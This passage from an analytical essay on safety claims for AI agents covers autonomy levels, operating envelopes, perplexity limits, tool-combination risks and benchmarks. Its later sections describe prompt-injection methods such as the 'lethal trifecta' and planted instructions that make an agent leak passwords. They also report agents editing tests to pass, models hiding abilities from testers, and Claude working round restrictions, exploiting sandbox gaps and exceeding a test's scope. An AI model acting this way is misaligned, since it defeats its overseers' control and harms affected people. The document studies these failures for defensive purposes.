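Even a correct level doesn't show how well the user performs the role. In the earlier bug-fixing example, engineers miss 5% of the agent's harmful changes, so 1 task in 2,000 harms the shop. If the engineers were only observers, every harmful change would go live, and the rate would rise to 1 in 100. If they remained approvers but became so busy that they missed half of the harmful changes, the rate would be 1 in 200. The agent would still be at Level 4, but the rate would be five times what the sample claim allows. Feng and colleagues list the danger of rubber-stamping among their open questions, along with how an agent can reliably recognise consequential actions.

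### What an organisation allows

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, add a procedure for choosing the level. Most of them work for an ExxonMobil engineering company, which has to review many different agents. They find the five user roles clear, but want a way to assess what an agent can do and how serious its mistakes could be. They also criticise levels modelled on SAE's for putting ability and permission on a single scale, since an employee who is fully able to do a task may still need approval first.

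They therefore use two scales. One rates an agent's capability from C1, for a program that returns results when called, to C5, for one that could run an entire operation. The other sets its allowed autonomy:

| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Carry out the task, calling the agent as needed | Perform one bounded step |
| A2 | Give instructions and act on the advice | Recommend |
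| A3 | Supervise | Act, if a person approves or the action is reversible or has safeguards |
| A4 | Set goals and constraints | Act without approval of individual steps |
| A5 | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. An agent with capability level C3, for example, can get autonomy level A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that autonomy level is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the level and ask again. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues applied this procedure to a data engineering agent already in use and gave it less autonomy than its capability would have permitted. They expect most agents to operate at A1 to A3.

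The procedure depends heavily on where the agent works. Zheng and colleagues consider a coding agent's changes reversible when it saves them to a repository with a full history, but they consider an agent's commands to a chemical plant irreversible. Two agents with the same model and the same supervisor could therefore warrant different levels. The difficult step is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and Zheng and colleagues rely on their company's existing questionnaires and advisers for that. Their framework makes the decision more orderly but doesn't supply the evidence for it.

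### Why a level needs a domain

Without a stated ODD, a buyer couldn't tell whether "SAE Level 4" meant a campus shuttle or a robotaxi that covers a city.

An agent's level is a little more informative by itself. "The user only approves consequential actions" describes how the agent works even if nobody specifies the task, but it doesn't support a safety claim. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The level is the same in both cases, so whether it is acceptable depends on the environment.

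Their certificate deals with this by specifying the agent's tools and environment. That already makes it a bounded claim, with the user's role as one of its terms, so supporters of operating envelopes could accept it without conceding anything. Either set of levels could also provide the autonomy scale that Bensalem and colleagues' adjustable envelope lacks.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. An envelope that omits the user's role is incomplete, because the same tools can lead to very different rates of harm depending on that role. If a claim specifies only the level of human oversight, readers know who might catch a mistake but not how bad it could be.

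### Claims about the model itself

The case for certifying the model is a greater challenge to operating envelopes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work assesses a system where people use it, and a self-driving car's ODD is one of the paper's examples. Upstream work assesses a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example by testing whether it could evade human control or help someone make a bomb.

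McDermid and colleagues come from the downstream tradition and share much of Khlaaf's scepticism about generic assessment. They point out that a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before maintenance staff approach it. Car engineers have a method for analysing a part without knowing its use, but in their experience it is hard to apply even to a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every arrangement is more work than analysing an actual design.

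They still see a place for upstream claims, partly because many agents can share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents on the same model, and each correctly claims that its agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in any week. If the failures are unrelated, about one company has a failure each week, and six or more have one in the same week about once every 30 years. If the failures all come from a single defect in the model, there might be none for 19 years and then 1,000 in one week. Each company's claim is true in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which one applies.

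Safety engineers call it a common cause failure when several systems fail because of a single shared cause. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the booking systems for every kind of transport failing in the same way at the same time. An envelope that names the model version would help companies know when to stop using that version after one of them discovers a defect, but it wouldn't help if all their agents failed within the same hour.

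Models can be copied, which is another reason for upstream claims. A model's weights are files containing the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them gets the model without any of the software that limits it, such as the shop's refund cap. The shop's bounded claim would still be true, but it would not protect the thief's victims. An envelope could defend against theft only indirectly, by limiting who can reach the files. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights.

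Some people also fear behaviour that an envelope wouldn't contain, such as a model hiding what it can do during tests or undermining its overseers. Supporters of envelopes can reply that software outside the model should enforce the limits. That works as long as the model can't defeat the software, and agents have already exceeded their authority in some cases. But how strong the software needs to be depends on the model's ability, which has to be assessed first. A model that hides its behaviour could also undermine the evidence for an envelope, because much of that evidence comes from tests.

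However, upstream tests can't settle whether an agent is safe to use. McDermid and colleagues noted that safety engineers may aim for an unsafe failure rate of one in a million operations or lower, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the model can do with a bad request. It might be tolerable for a model that only suggests blog post titles, but would not be for one that controls medical equipment.

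### A limit on how well models predict

The most prominent recent proposal about models would limit their ability directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen in training. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. For n tokens,

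perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p).

If the model gives half of the tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The expression inside the outer brackets is the model's loss, so a limit on perplexity is also a limit on loss.

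Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this plan would require safeguards before each step up.

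Like an ODD, the proposal would have developers state a boundary in advance, stay inside it and expand it only when they had evidence. But it would limit what developers build, rather than where a system works. The boundary would apply to a model on a secure server as much as to one in a commercial product, so it could cover stolen copies and internal use, which a customer's envelope can't.

Loss misses large gains in capability. In the two main stages of training, developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Loss does not depend on the second stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explained in his reply for the company (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of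 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's figures show the same thing over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2. A limit would therefore slow the kind of progress OpenAI is now making, but a similar limit in 2023 would have missed most of the progress that followed.

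In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the capability score of reasoning models with public weights rises about half as fast at a given perplexity as the score of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is far from sure that it does, especially because companies under a limit would put more effort into other methods.

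Kaplan doesn't reject the idea. He published Anthropic's loss curve in response, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that the industry must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks using it as a limit has drawbacks, which a full set of rules would have to offset. In Lorica's summary, a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the extra time to find better training methods.

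Developers could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on text containing a Z because it gives a token there zero probability. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki doesn't name one. They would prefer a limit that also restricted the build-up of unused training methods.

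The main objection from the envelope view is that a model's perplexity doesn't depend on how it is used. The shop's agent has the same perplexity whether it can refund £50 or £50,000. Excessive permissions let Replit's agent delete a live database in 2025, when models were much weaker than those OpenAI wants to limit. Pachocki recognises that the measure is disconnected from evaluations people can act on. A perplexity limit might slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, but a company would learn almost nothing from it about whether its agent is safe.

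### Where the claims fit together

One practical reason to divide the safety claim between a model's developer and its customers is that the developer can't inspect every customer's permissions, and few customers can inspect how the developer trained the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for doing so. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The proposed safety case links an ethical argument, an argument about the whole system, and arguments about the models inside it.

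The ethical argument addresses whether the benefits and risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. The system argument starts from hazards in a stated operating context, much like the safety case for a car's ODD, but it also has to show that the system remains sufficiently safe outside that context. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues for each dangerous ability either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

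Habli and colleagues think some abilities, including hiding behaviour during tests and undermining oversight, are concerning in any setting. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't exhibit these abilities, and then to assess the safety risk once somebody has chosen a use, rather than label the abilities safe or unsafe in the abstract.

In one example, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis could harm patients by recommending a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The original version recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Engineers altered the training to penalise large changes and gave the model information about the previous dose, which reduced the figure to 8%. They could do this because they knew how the model would be used and controlled it. A shop that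 rents a language model knows how it will be used but usually can't retrain it, so the shop has to pass its findings to the developer or add its own limits.

The model's developer can also pass information to the user. McDermid and colleagues suggest using the general faults that upstream testers find as prompts for downstream analysis. For example, if the testers reported that a model sometimes games its objectives, an engineer at the shop could ask how a bug-fixing agent might do that, and realise that it could edit the tests until its faulty repair passed. Making the test files read-only would prevent this.

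The table applies this division to the bug-fixing agent, with invented entries.

| Subject of the claim | Who supports it | Sample claim | What requires a new check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Its developer, with outside testers | This version did not hide its abilities in tests, and could not break out of the kind of sandbox the shop uses | A new version of the model, or a new method of attack |
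| Operating envelope | The shop | The agent can't reach live systems, customer data or payment code | A new tool, permission or repository |
| Human oversight | The shop, with an outside assessor | An engineer approves every change to the live shop, and misses at most 5% of the harmful ones | New staff, a heavier workload or more convincing mistakes |

These claims depend on each other. A more capable model might escape from a sandbox that held the previous one, and might write harmful changes that engineers are less likely to catch. A new version can therefore invalidate the entire table even if the shop changes nothing. Replacing the engineer with a second AI model would introduce another dependency. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so the second model might miss the mistakes that the first one makes.

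Regulators could divide the work in a similar way. McDermid and colleagues suggest that existing regulators assess AI within their own fields, so a maritime agency would examine a program that plans ships' voyages. National AI regulators would handle risks that cut across fields and share what they know about the models. Anthropic has proposed opening some of the upstream evidence to outsiders. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

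No one has yet fully demonstrated the combined safety case on an AI agent. Habli and colleagues offer templates and separate examples, and call for urgent case studies of actual AI systems. They also acknowledge that safety cases in general still lack robust evidence of effectiveness after six decades of use, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

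## Whether a list of tools and permissions captures what an agent can do

The envelope view assumes that someone can work out the worst an agent could do by reading its list of tools and permissions. This is realistic for a narrow tool. A tool that takes an order number and returns that order can, at worst, show the model an order it shouldn't see.

A command line, by contrast, accepts any text and can run any program on the computer, including one the agent has just written. A browser is almost as open. Just by clicking and typing, an agent on a supplier's website can check a price, order 500 chairs or change the account's password. The command line and the browser are each one entry on the list, but nobody could write down everything an agent can do with them.

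### Functions nobody listed

Two narrow tools can add up to an open-ended one. The bug-fixing agent has no command line, but it can edit a file and run the tests, so it can write any program into a test file and run it.

Some agents also add tools of their own. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes experiments in which agents wrote and stored tools, often with security flaws, and reused them later. In one example, an agent built a tool to find personal details in customer data, then used it on medical data, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients. This tool didn't exist when the agent's original list was approved, so nobody could have assessed it then.

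A developer could instead check each command before it runs, but *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, points out that such a check may cover only the proposed call and miss what other programs or remote services do as a result. A command that starts a clean-up script looks the same whether the script deletes ten temporary files or the whole customer database.

Narrower tools seem to reduce violations, though many remain. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a medical records assistant on 300 tasks. With two generic tools that could send any request to the records system, the agent broke at least one checkable rule in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools for the same system, it did so in 23%. The researchers couldn't classify about 10% of the runs with generic tools, so the exact size of this gap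 is uncertain. On 50 further tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, the figures were 78% with generic tools and 62% with specific ones.

An open-ended tool can still have limited effects if its permissions are narrow. If a command line runs in a sandbox that contains one folder and has no network connection, the worst the agent can do is destroy that folder, as long as the sandbox works. Each outside connection weakens this limit because it adds another system's functions to the agent's. For example, an agent with permission to use the supplier's website can do whatever the supplier lets that account do.

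### Safe tools in unsafe combinations

Suppose an assistant can read its user's private files, read web pages and send messages. Each of these abilities may be acceptable alone. An agent that can only read private files can't send them to anyone, and one that can only read web pages has no private data to leak. But if an agent has all three abilities, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page for it to find the user's passwords and send them to a stranger, and the agent may follow them without exceeding its permissions. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

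The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". He explains that everything the model receives ends up in one sequence of text, and that models can't reliably tell which parts came from their user (Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). He lists cases from Microsoft, Google, Slack and others, most of which the companies fixed by closing the route through which the data could leave.

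Spera (2026) states the problem formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Suppose a forbidden result requires two abilities. An agent with only one of them can't reach it, but an agent with both can. Checking each ability separately therefore can't guarantee that an agent with both is safe. The proof is very short, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar from other fields. Spera's company has a provisional patent on a checking method.

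The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. Ten tools give 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations, or 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 if each tool can be absent, read-only or fully enabled. The order of use also matters, because a web page that the agent reads after sending a message can't affect that message.

Most combinations are probably harmless. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of harmful combinations among "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They labelled 1,520 skills from a public registry by which of eight abilities each had, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs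 of these skills did.

Many of these were false alarms, because the labels came from an automatic text search that could mistake a sentence in a skill's documentation for a real ability. A person's review of 200 flagged combinations suggests that about 18% of all those flagged are real risks. With some further assumptions, about 4% of all pairs are risky, or about eight of the 190 pairs among 20 skills installed at random. This is a rough estimate, because there was only one reviewer, who had already seen two AI models' verdicts.

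A risky pair of skills makes a harmful action possible, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to take it. Wang and colleagues sent six models the same request to download and run a suspicious program. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair installed, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. Counting dangerous combinations therefore helps identify the worst case, but is little help in estimating how often it will happen.

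### Grouping tools by their effects

A developer doesn't have to examine 1,023 combinations if one rule can deal with many of the dangerous ones. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is such a rule, aimed at prompt injection. It uses three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

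An agent may have at most two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions or the developer must add another reliable check.

However many tools there are, a combination of them can have only eight profiles, depending on which of the three properties it includes, and the rule restricts only the profile with all three. Suppose that of the ten tools, three have only property A, three have only B, two have only C, and two have none. An unsafe combination needs at least one A tool (7 ways to choose), at least one B tool (7 ways) and at least one C tool (3 ways), and may include either, both or neither of the remaining two (4 ways). So 7 × 7 × 3 × 4 = 588 of the 1,023 combinations are unsafe, and the developer can deal with them all at once. An eleventh tool would create 1,024 new combinations, but the developer would only need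 to decide which of the three properties it has.

The online shop's complaints agent has all three of the rule's properties because it reads messages from strangers, searches order records, and sends emails and refunds. Limiting its emails to customers with open complaints doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker could file a complaint containing an instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The shop could have a clerk approve every email, or it could restrict the search tool to orders placed by the person who complained, so that an attacker could learn only about their own orders.

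However, the attacker might still talk the agent into a £50 refund. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, likes Meta's rule but similarly objects that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also relabelled the permitted pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is fair, but someone still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and a refund system with a £50 cap could be classed as sensitive or not.

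Sorting tools by their effects also doesn't make open-ended tools easier to approve. A browser that is logged in to the user's accounts has all three properties by itself. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that also had all three. Under Meta's rule, the developer must supervise an agent with such a tool or remove something, such as the saved logins. Meta adds that the rule doesn't protect against other problems, including an agent's own mistakes and excessive privileges.

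### Rain, darkness and speed

Driving conditions interact in the same way. Suppose a robotaxi takes half a second to react and then brakes hard. With plausible figures for tyre grip, it needs about 32 metres to stop from 40 mph on a dry road and 50 metres on a wet one. From 20 mph on a wet road, it needs 15 metres. If its sensors can detect a pedestrian at 100 metres by day and 40 metres in the dark, the car can stop in time with any two of rain, darkness and a speed of 40 mph, but not with all three.

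Scenario testing deals with this by varying the conditions together. Engineers take a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, give each condition a range of values, and run many combinations in simulation. They run more tests where the car comes close to failing, and repeat some on a track to check the simulator. Ten conditions that are each on or off give 1,024 combinations, but engineers can choose six tests that include every combination of settings for any two conditions, or twelve that do so for any three.

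The same arithmetic works for tools, but engineers learn less from each test. For a car, speed, grip and sensor range fit into one formula, so engineers can predict the collision from separate measurements, and a test at 38 mph is informative about 40 mph. There is no such formula for a file reader and a message sender. Engineers also learn little about an available tool that the agent never uses. Unlike rain, an attacker can search for the one combination that the testers missed.

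### Rules for an agent with one job

Lists work best for agents that do one kind of work. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for agent safety and security, and only seven included rules specific enough to check. Two of the seven had rules only for individual tasks. The other five had rules for an agent's general behaviour, and all five covered agents with a fixed job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules for an agent's general behaviour.

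They then asked which rules a symbolic guardrail could enforce. A symbolic guardrail is ordinary program code that blocks any action that breaks a rule, without relying on an AI model to judge the action. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.

| Agent | Rules examined | Enforceable in ordinary code |
| --- | --- | --- |
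| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable rules. The other five, all for the medical assistant, needed software that tracks the order of tool calls or the movement of data. Few of these rules therefore involved interactions between tools, probably because the agents had narrow tools and no command line or open internet access. The medical rules are also weaker evidence than the rest, because the medical benchmark came without rules and the researchers used language models to write them.

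When GPT-5 received the rules only as written instructions, it broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks with the specific tools. The guardrails reduced this to zero, which was almost guaranteed because the study counted only violations they were built to block. Their effect on task completion is more informative. Completion rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for the medical one, and barely changed for the airline one. One likely reason is that a blocked call came with an explanation, so the agent could try something else.

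The remaining 33 rules covered matters such as tone, made-up information and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't reliably recognise every way of asking. The airline could enforce a rule that requires the exact word "compensation", but this would turn away customers who phrase the request differently.

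General-purpose agents are harder to restrict because nobody knows in advance which actions need rules. An airline can forbid its agent from cancelling flights after departure because the agent cancels them through one known tool. If an agent has a command line, the software enforcing the rule would have to detect a cancellation among all the ways a program could contact an airline.

### Permission that depends on what the agent finds

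Even with a complete list of tools, whether an action is allowed may depend on facts the agent discovers during a task. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), similarly warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this problem, with 4,000 tasks in 1,000 families of four. Tasks in a family share the same tools and a similar workflow, but differ in how risky they look and whether they are permitted. The table shows an invented family for an agent that can edit customer records.

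| How the request looks | Permitted? | Request, and what the agent finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Yes | Archive old entries on a test account |
| Risky | Yes | Permanently delete a customer's entire history, which the customer has requested and the data team has approved |
| Routine | No | Tidy up a few old entries, which turn out to be evidence in a fraud inquiry |
| Risky | No | Delete the evidence of a fraud |

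The tool list would be identical for all four requests. An agent that judged them by appearance would get the second and third wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested 17 configurations: 14 models in a standard set-up and three inside existing agent software. GPT-5.5 avoided 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. A version of Qwen with its refusals removed avoided only 66.4% of those forbidden actions, but completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% and completed 58.7% of the permitted tasks, so greater caution doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

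These figures come from a simulation in which a language model produced the tools' responses and automated judges scored the results. Human scores were within one point of the judges' on a four-point scale in 91% of comparisons for helpfulness and 97% for risk.

Supporters of envelopes can reply that software could look up many of the relevant facts when the agent makes a call. For example, a database can record that the data team approved a deletion. But if the fraud inquiry is mentioned only in a long email thread, the model or a person has to decide whether the deletion should go ahead. A permission list can include conditions such as "only with recorded approval", but it can't cover every fact that would make an action wrong.

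Yang and colleagues also found that results changed with the software around the model. With the same tools and task instructions, GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking permitted tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cautious in DeepSeek's own agent software than in the standard set-up. It avoided more of the routine-looking forbidden actions (94.3%, compared with 83.6%) but completed fewer of the permitted tasks (45.6%, compared with 55.9%). An envelope defined only by the model, tools and permissions would not capture these differences.

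### What evidence survives when a tool is added

Suppose the shop gives its complaints agent another tool that reads product reviews on the open web. Some of the shop's earlier evidence would no longer support the safety claim, but the shop wouldn't have to discard all of it.

| Evidence from before the change | Status afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The payment system rejects refunds above £50 | Still valid, unless the new tool gives another route to the money |
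| The search tool returns only the complaining customer's orders | Still valid, unless the new tool gives another route to the records |
| No combination of the old tools can send private data to a stranger | Still valid for the old tools, but the shop must check combinations that include the new one |
| The agent made few mistaken refunds in 5,000 test complaints | Needs a new sample |
| An attacker found a way to trick the agent | Assume that it still works until a new test shows otherwise |

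When an agent is given a new tool, limits enforced by software are more likely to still hold than earlier results about the model's behaviour. The tool's description becomes part of the text the model receives, so it can change the model's choices even in tasks that don't use the tool. Replacing the underlying model would cast even more doubt on those results.

The shop can limit retesting by separating tasks that use the new tool from tasks that don't. Suppose the agent uses the tool in 10% of complaints. The shop could rerun a sample of the other 90% to check whether the old failure rate still holds, and spend most of its effort on the 10%. If the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 without the tool and 1 in 200 with it, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,050, and more than half of the failures would occur in complaints where the agent uses the tool.

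Removing a tool is usually easier than adding one. In Spera's model, every addition requires a fresh check, but any subset of a safe set of abilities is also safe, because taking an ability away can't make a new result reachable. Real agents don't always follow this subset rule. An agent that loses its order lookup tool can't leak orders, but it might start guessing how much a customer paid and refund the wrong amount.

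Wang and colleagues propose a check for each new skill a user installs. The check combines the new skill's abilities with those already present and looks for any forbidden combination that wasn't there before. It takes less than a millisecond, so a registry or an agent could run it at every installation. However, it finds only the ten combinations on its list and depends on correct labels.

Developers could directly test whether they can assess a set of tools in parts. They could measure an agent's failures with each of ten tools alone and with each of the 45 pairs, then use the results to predict which larger sets it should fail with, in what way and how often. They would then test the agent with a random sample of larger sets, including against attackers who know which tools it has. Wang and colleagues' scan is a step towards this, but it predicts which harmful actions are possible, not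 how often an agent takes them.

If tests of single tools and pairs of tools correctly predicted how several agents would perform with the full set on many kinds of task, adding an eleventh tool would require 11 new sets of tests, one for the tool alone and one for each new pair. If serious failures kept appearing that those tests hadn't predicted, developers would need separate evidence for each complete tool set they release.

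## Whether an agent stays within its limits and can stop safely

Even a complete list of what an agent can do wouldn't show whether it stays within what it is allowed to do. A car leaves its ODD because fog rolls in or its software fails to recognise a closed lane, not because it is trying to leave. An agent's surroundings can also change, for example when the shop's website goes down halfway through a repair. But an agent can also cross a limit because the limit prevents it from finishing a task, and an attacker can make it cross one by planting text in its inputs.

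Total risk under a bounded safety claim depends on how much of the exposure falls outside the envelope, and an agent's limits can affect that amount. Setting a stricter rain limit for a robotaxi doesn't change how hard it rains, but an agent with stricter limits will run into them more often, and each time it may try to find a way around them.

### Three kinds of limit

The online shop's £50 cap on refunds can be a rule in the payment system or, much less securely, a sentence in the agent's instructions. If an engineer types £500 by mistake when setting the rule, the payment system will reliably enforce the wrong cap.

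Each kind needs its own evidence. Security testers can attack the payment system, and researchers can measure how often the model obeys a written cap, but neither result shows whether someone entered the correct cap.

Software-enforced limits have held up fairly well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests inside the company's own sandbox software, its monitors found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. They did find several sandboxes that people had misconfigured, and models had used the gaps, though without compromising any outside system. The review covers one company's sandbox and relies on that company's monitors, so it can't show that a more capable model would also fail to get out.

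### Limits that exist only in words

Many agents get their job from a written instruction, such as "answer questions about appointments and nothing else". Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OFFTOPICEVAL*, measured how well models keep to such instructions. They gave 20 models with public weights 21 jobs each. For each job, they wrote 50 questions within its scope and used 3,351 factual exam questions outside it. Another model reworded the exam questions to look like part of the agent's job without changing the underlying request. They also ran all the tests in Chinese and Hindi.

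The table gives English results for five of the larger models.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

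The paper reports that models failed to refuse 12.24% of plain off-topic questions and 70.72% of disguised ones, but these headline figures don't match its detailed results. The 12.24% is the average for Llama, Qwen and Gemma in the table above, and the same three models failed on about 83% of disguised questions. The 70.72 appears to be the increase between those two rates, in percentage points. Across the 12 models in the paper's main comparison, the English failure rates average about 30% for plain questions and 74% for disguised ones.

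Mistral had the best combined score, but it rejected more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted. Prompts that referred a model back to its written policy helped, with a reported gain of 41% for Llama-3.3.

Lei and colleagues argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this failure is a proxy for more serious ones. That may go too far, because the agents had no tools and an appointments assistant that answers a chemistry question hurts nobody. A model that breaks its limits on trivia might still keep to them when money is involved. The results do show that a written purpose is a poor barrier against a user who wants to get past it.

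SOPBench tests an agent's actions instead of its answers. In its first version, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) called *AgentOrca*, agents handled 663 tasks for a bank, a driving licence office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. Each service had conditions the agent had to follow, such as confirming that a customer was at least 16 and had passed the knowledge test before booking a driving test. A separate program, with the same conditions written in code, recorded whether each action was allowed. An agent passed a task only if it broke no condition, left the database in the right state and made every required check in the right order.

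OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, and the other models tested on all five domains passed between 31% and 49%. Models trained to reason at length did better. OpenAI's o1, which was tested only on the healthcare tasks, passed 92% of them, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Pass rates fell when users applied pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare dropped as low as 25% when the user tried to persuade it not to follow a rule.

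These models are now several generations old. A failed task also doesn't always mean the agent crossed a limit, because an agent also fails if it refuses something it should have done. But all 92 conditions were written as code to grade the agents, and a real bank could use the same code as a guardrail.

Newer models still break written rules. In tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 did so in at least a fifth of ordinary tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports a much lower figure from monitoring. The company's monitors found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is normally a single output, and a long task can involve many. If the bug-fixing agent produced 150 outputs per task, a rate of 0.01% per output could mean that it circumvents a restriction in as many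 as 1.5% of tasks. The monitoring figure also excludes any cases the monitors missed.

### Working round an obstacle

In OffTopicEval and SOPBench, the agent crosses a limit when it grants a request it should have refused. An agent can also cross a limit while carrying out an acceptable request, if the permitted way to do it is blocked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's family of models. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data whose owner had restricted it or charged for it, and bypassed limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than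 the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier.

Most of these cases followed a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company uses the term to mean that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. A limit in an operating envelope adds very little to a safety claim if it holds only while the agent has no reason to cross it.

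Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the model ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

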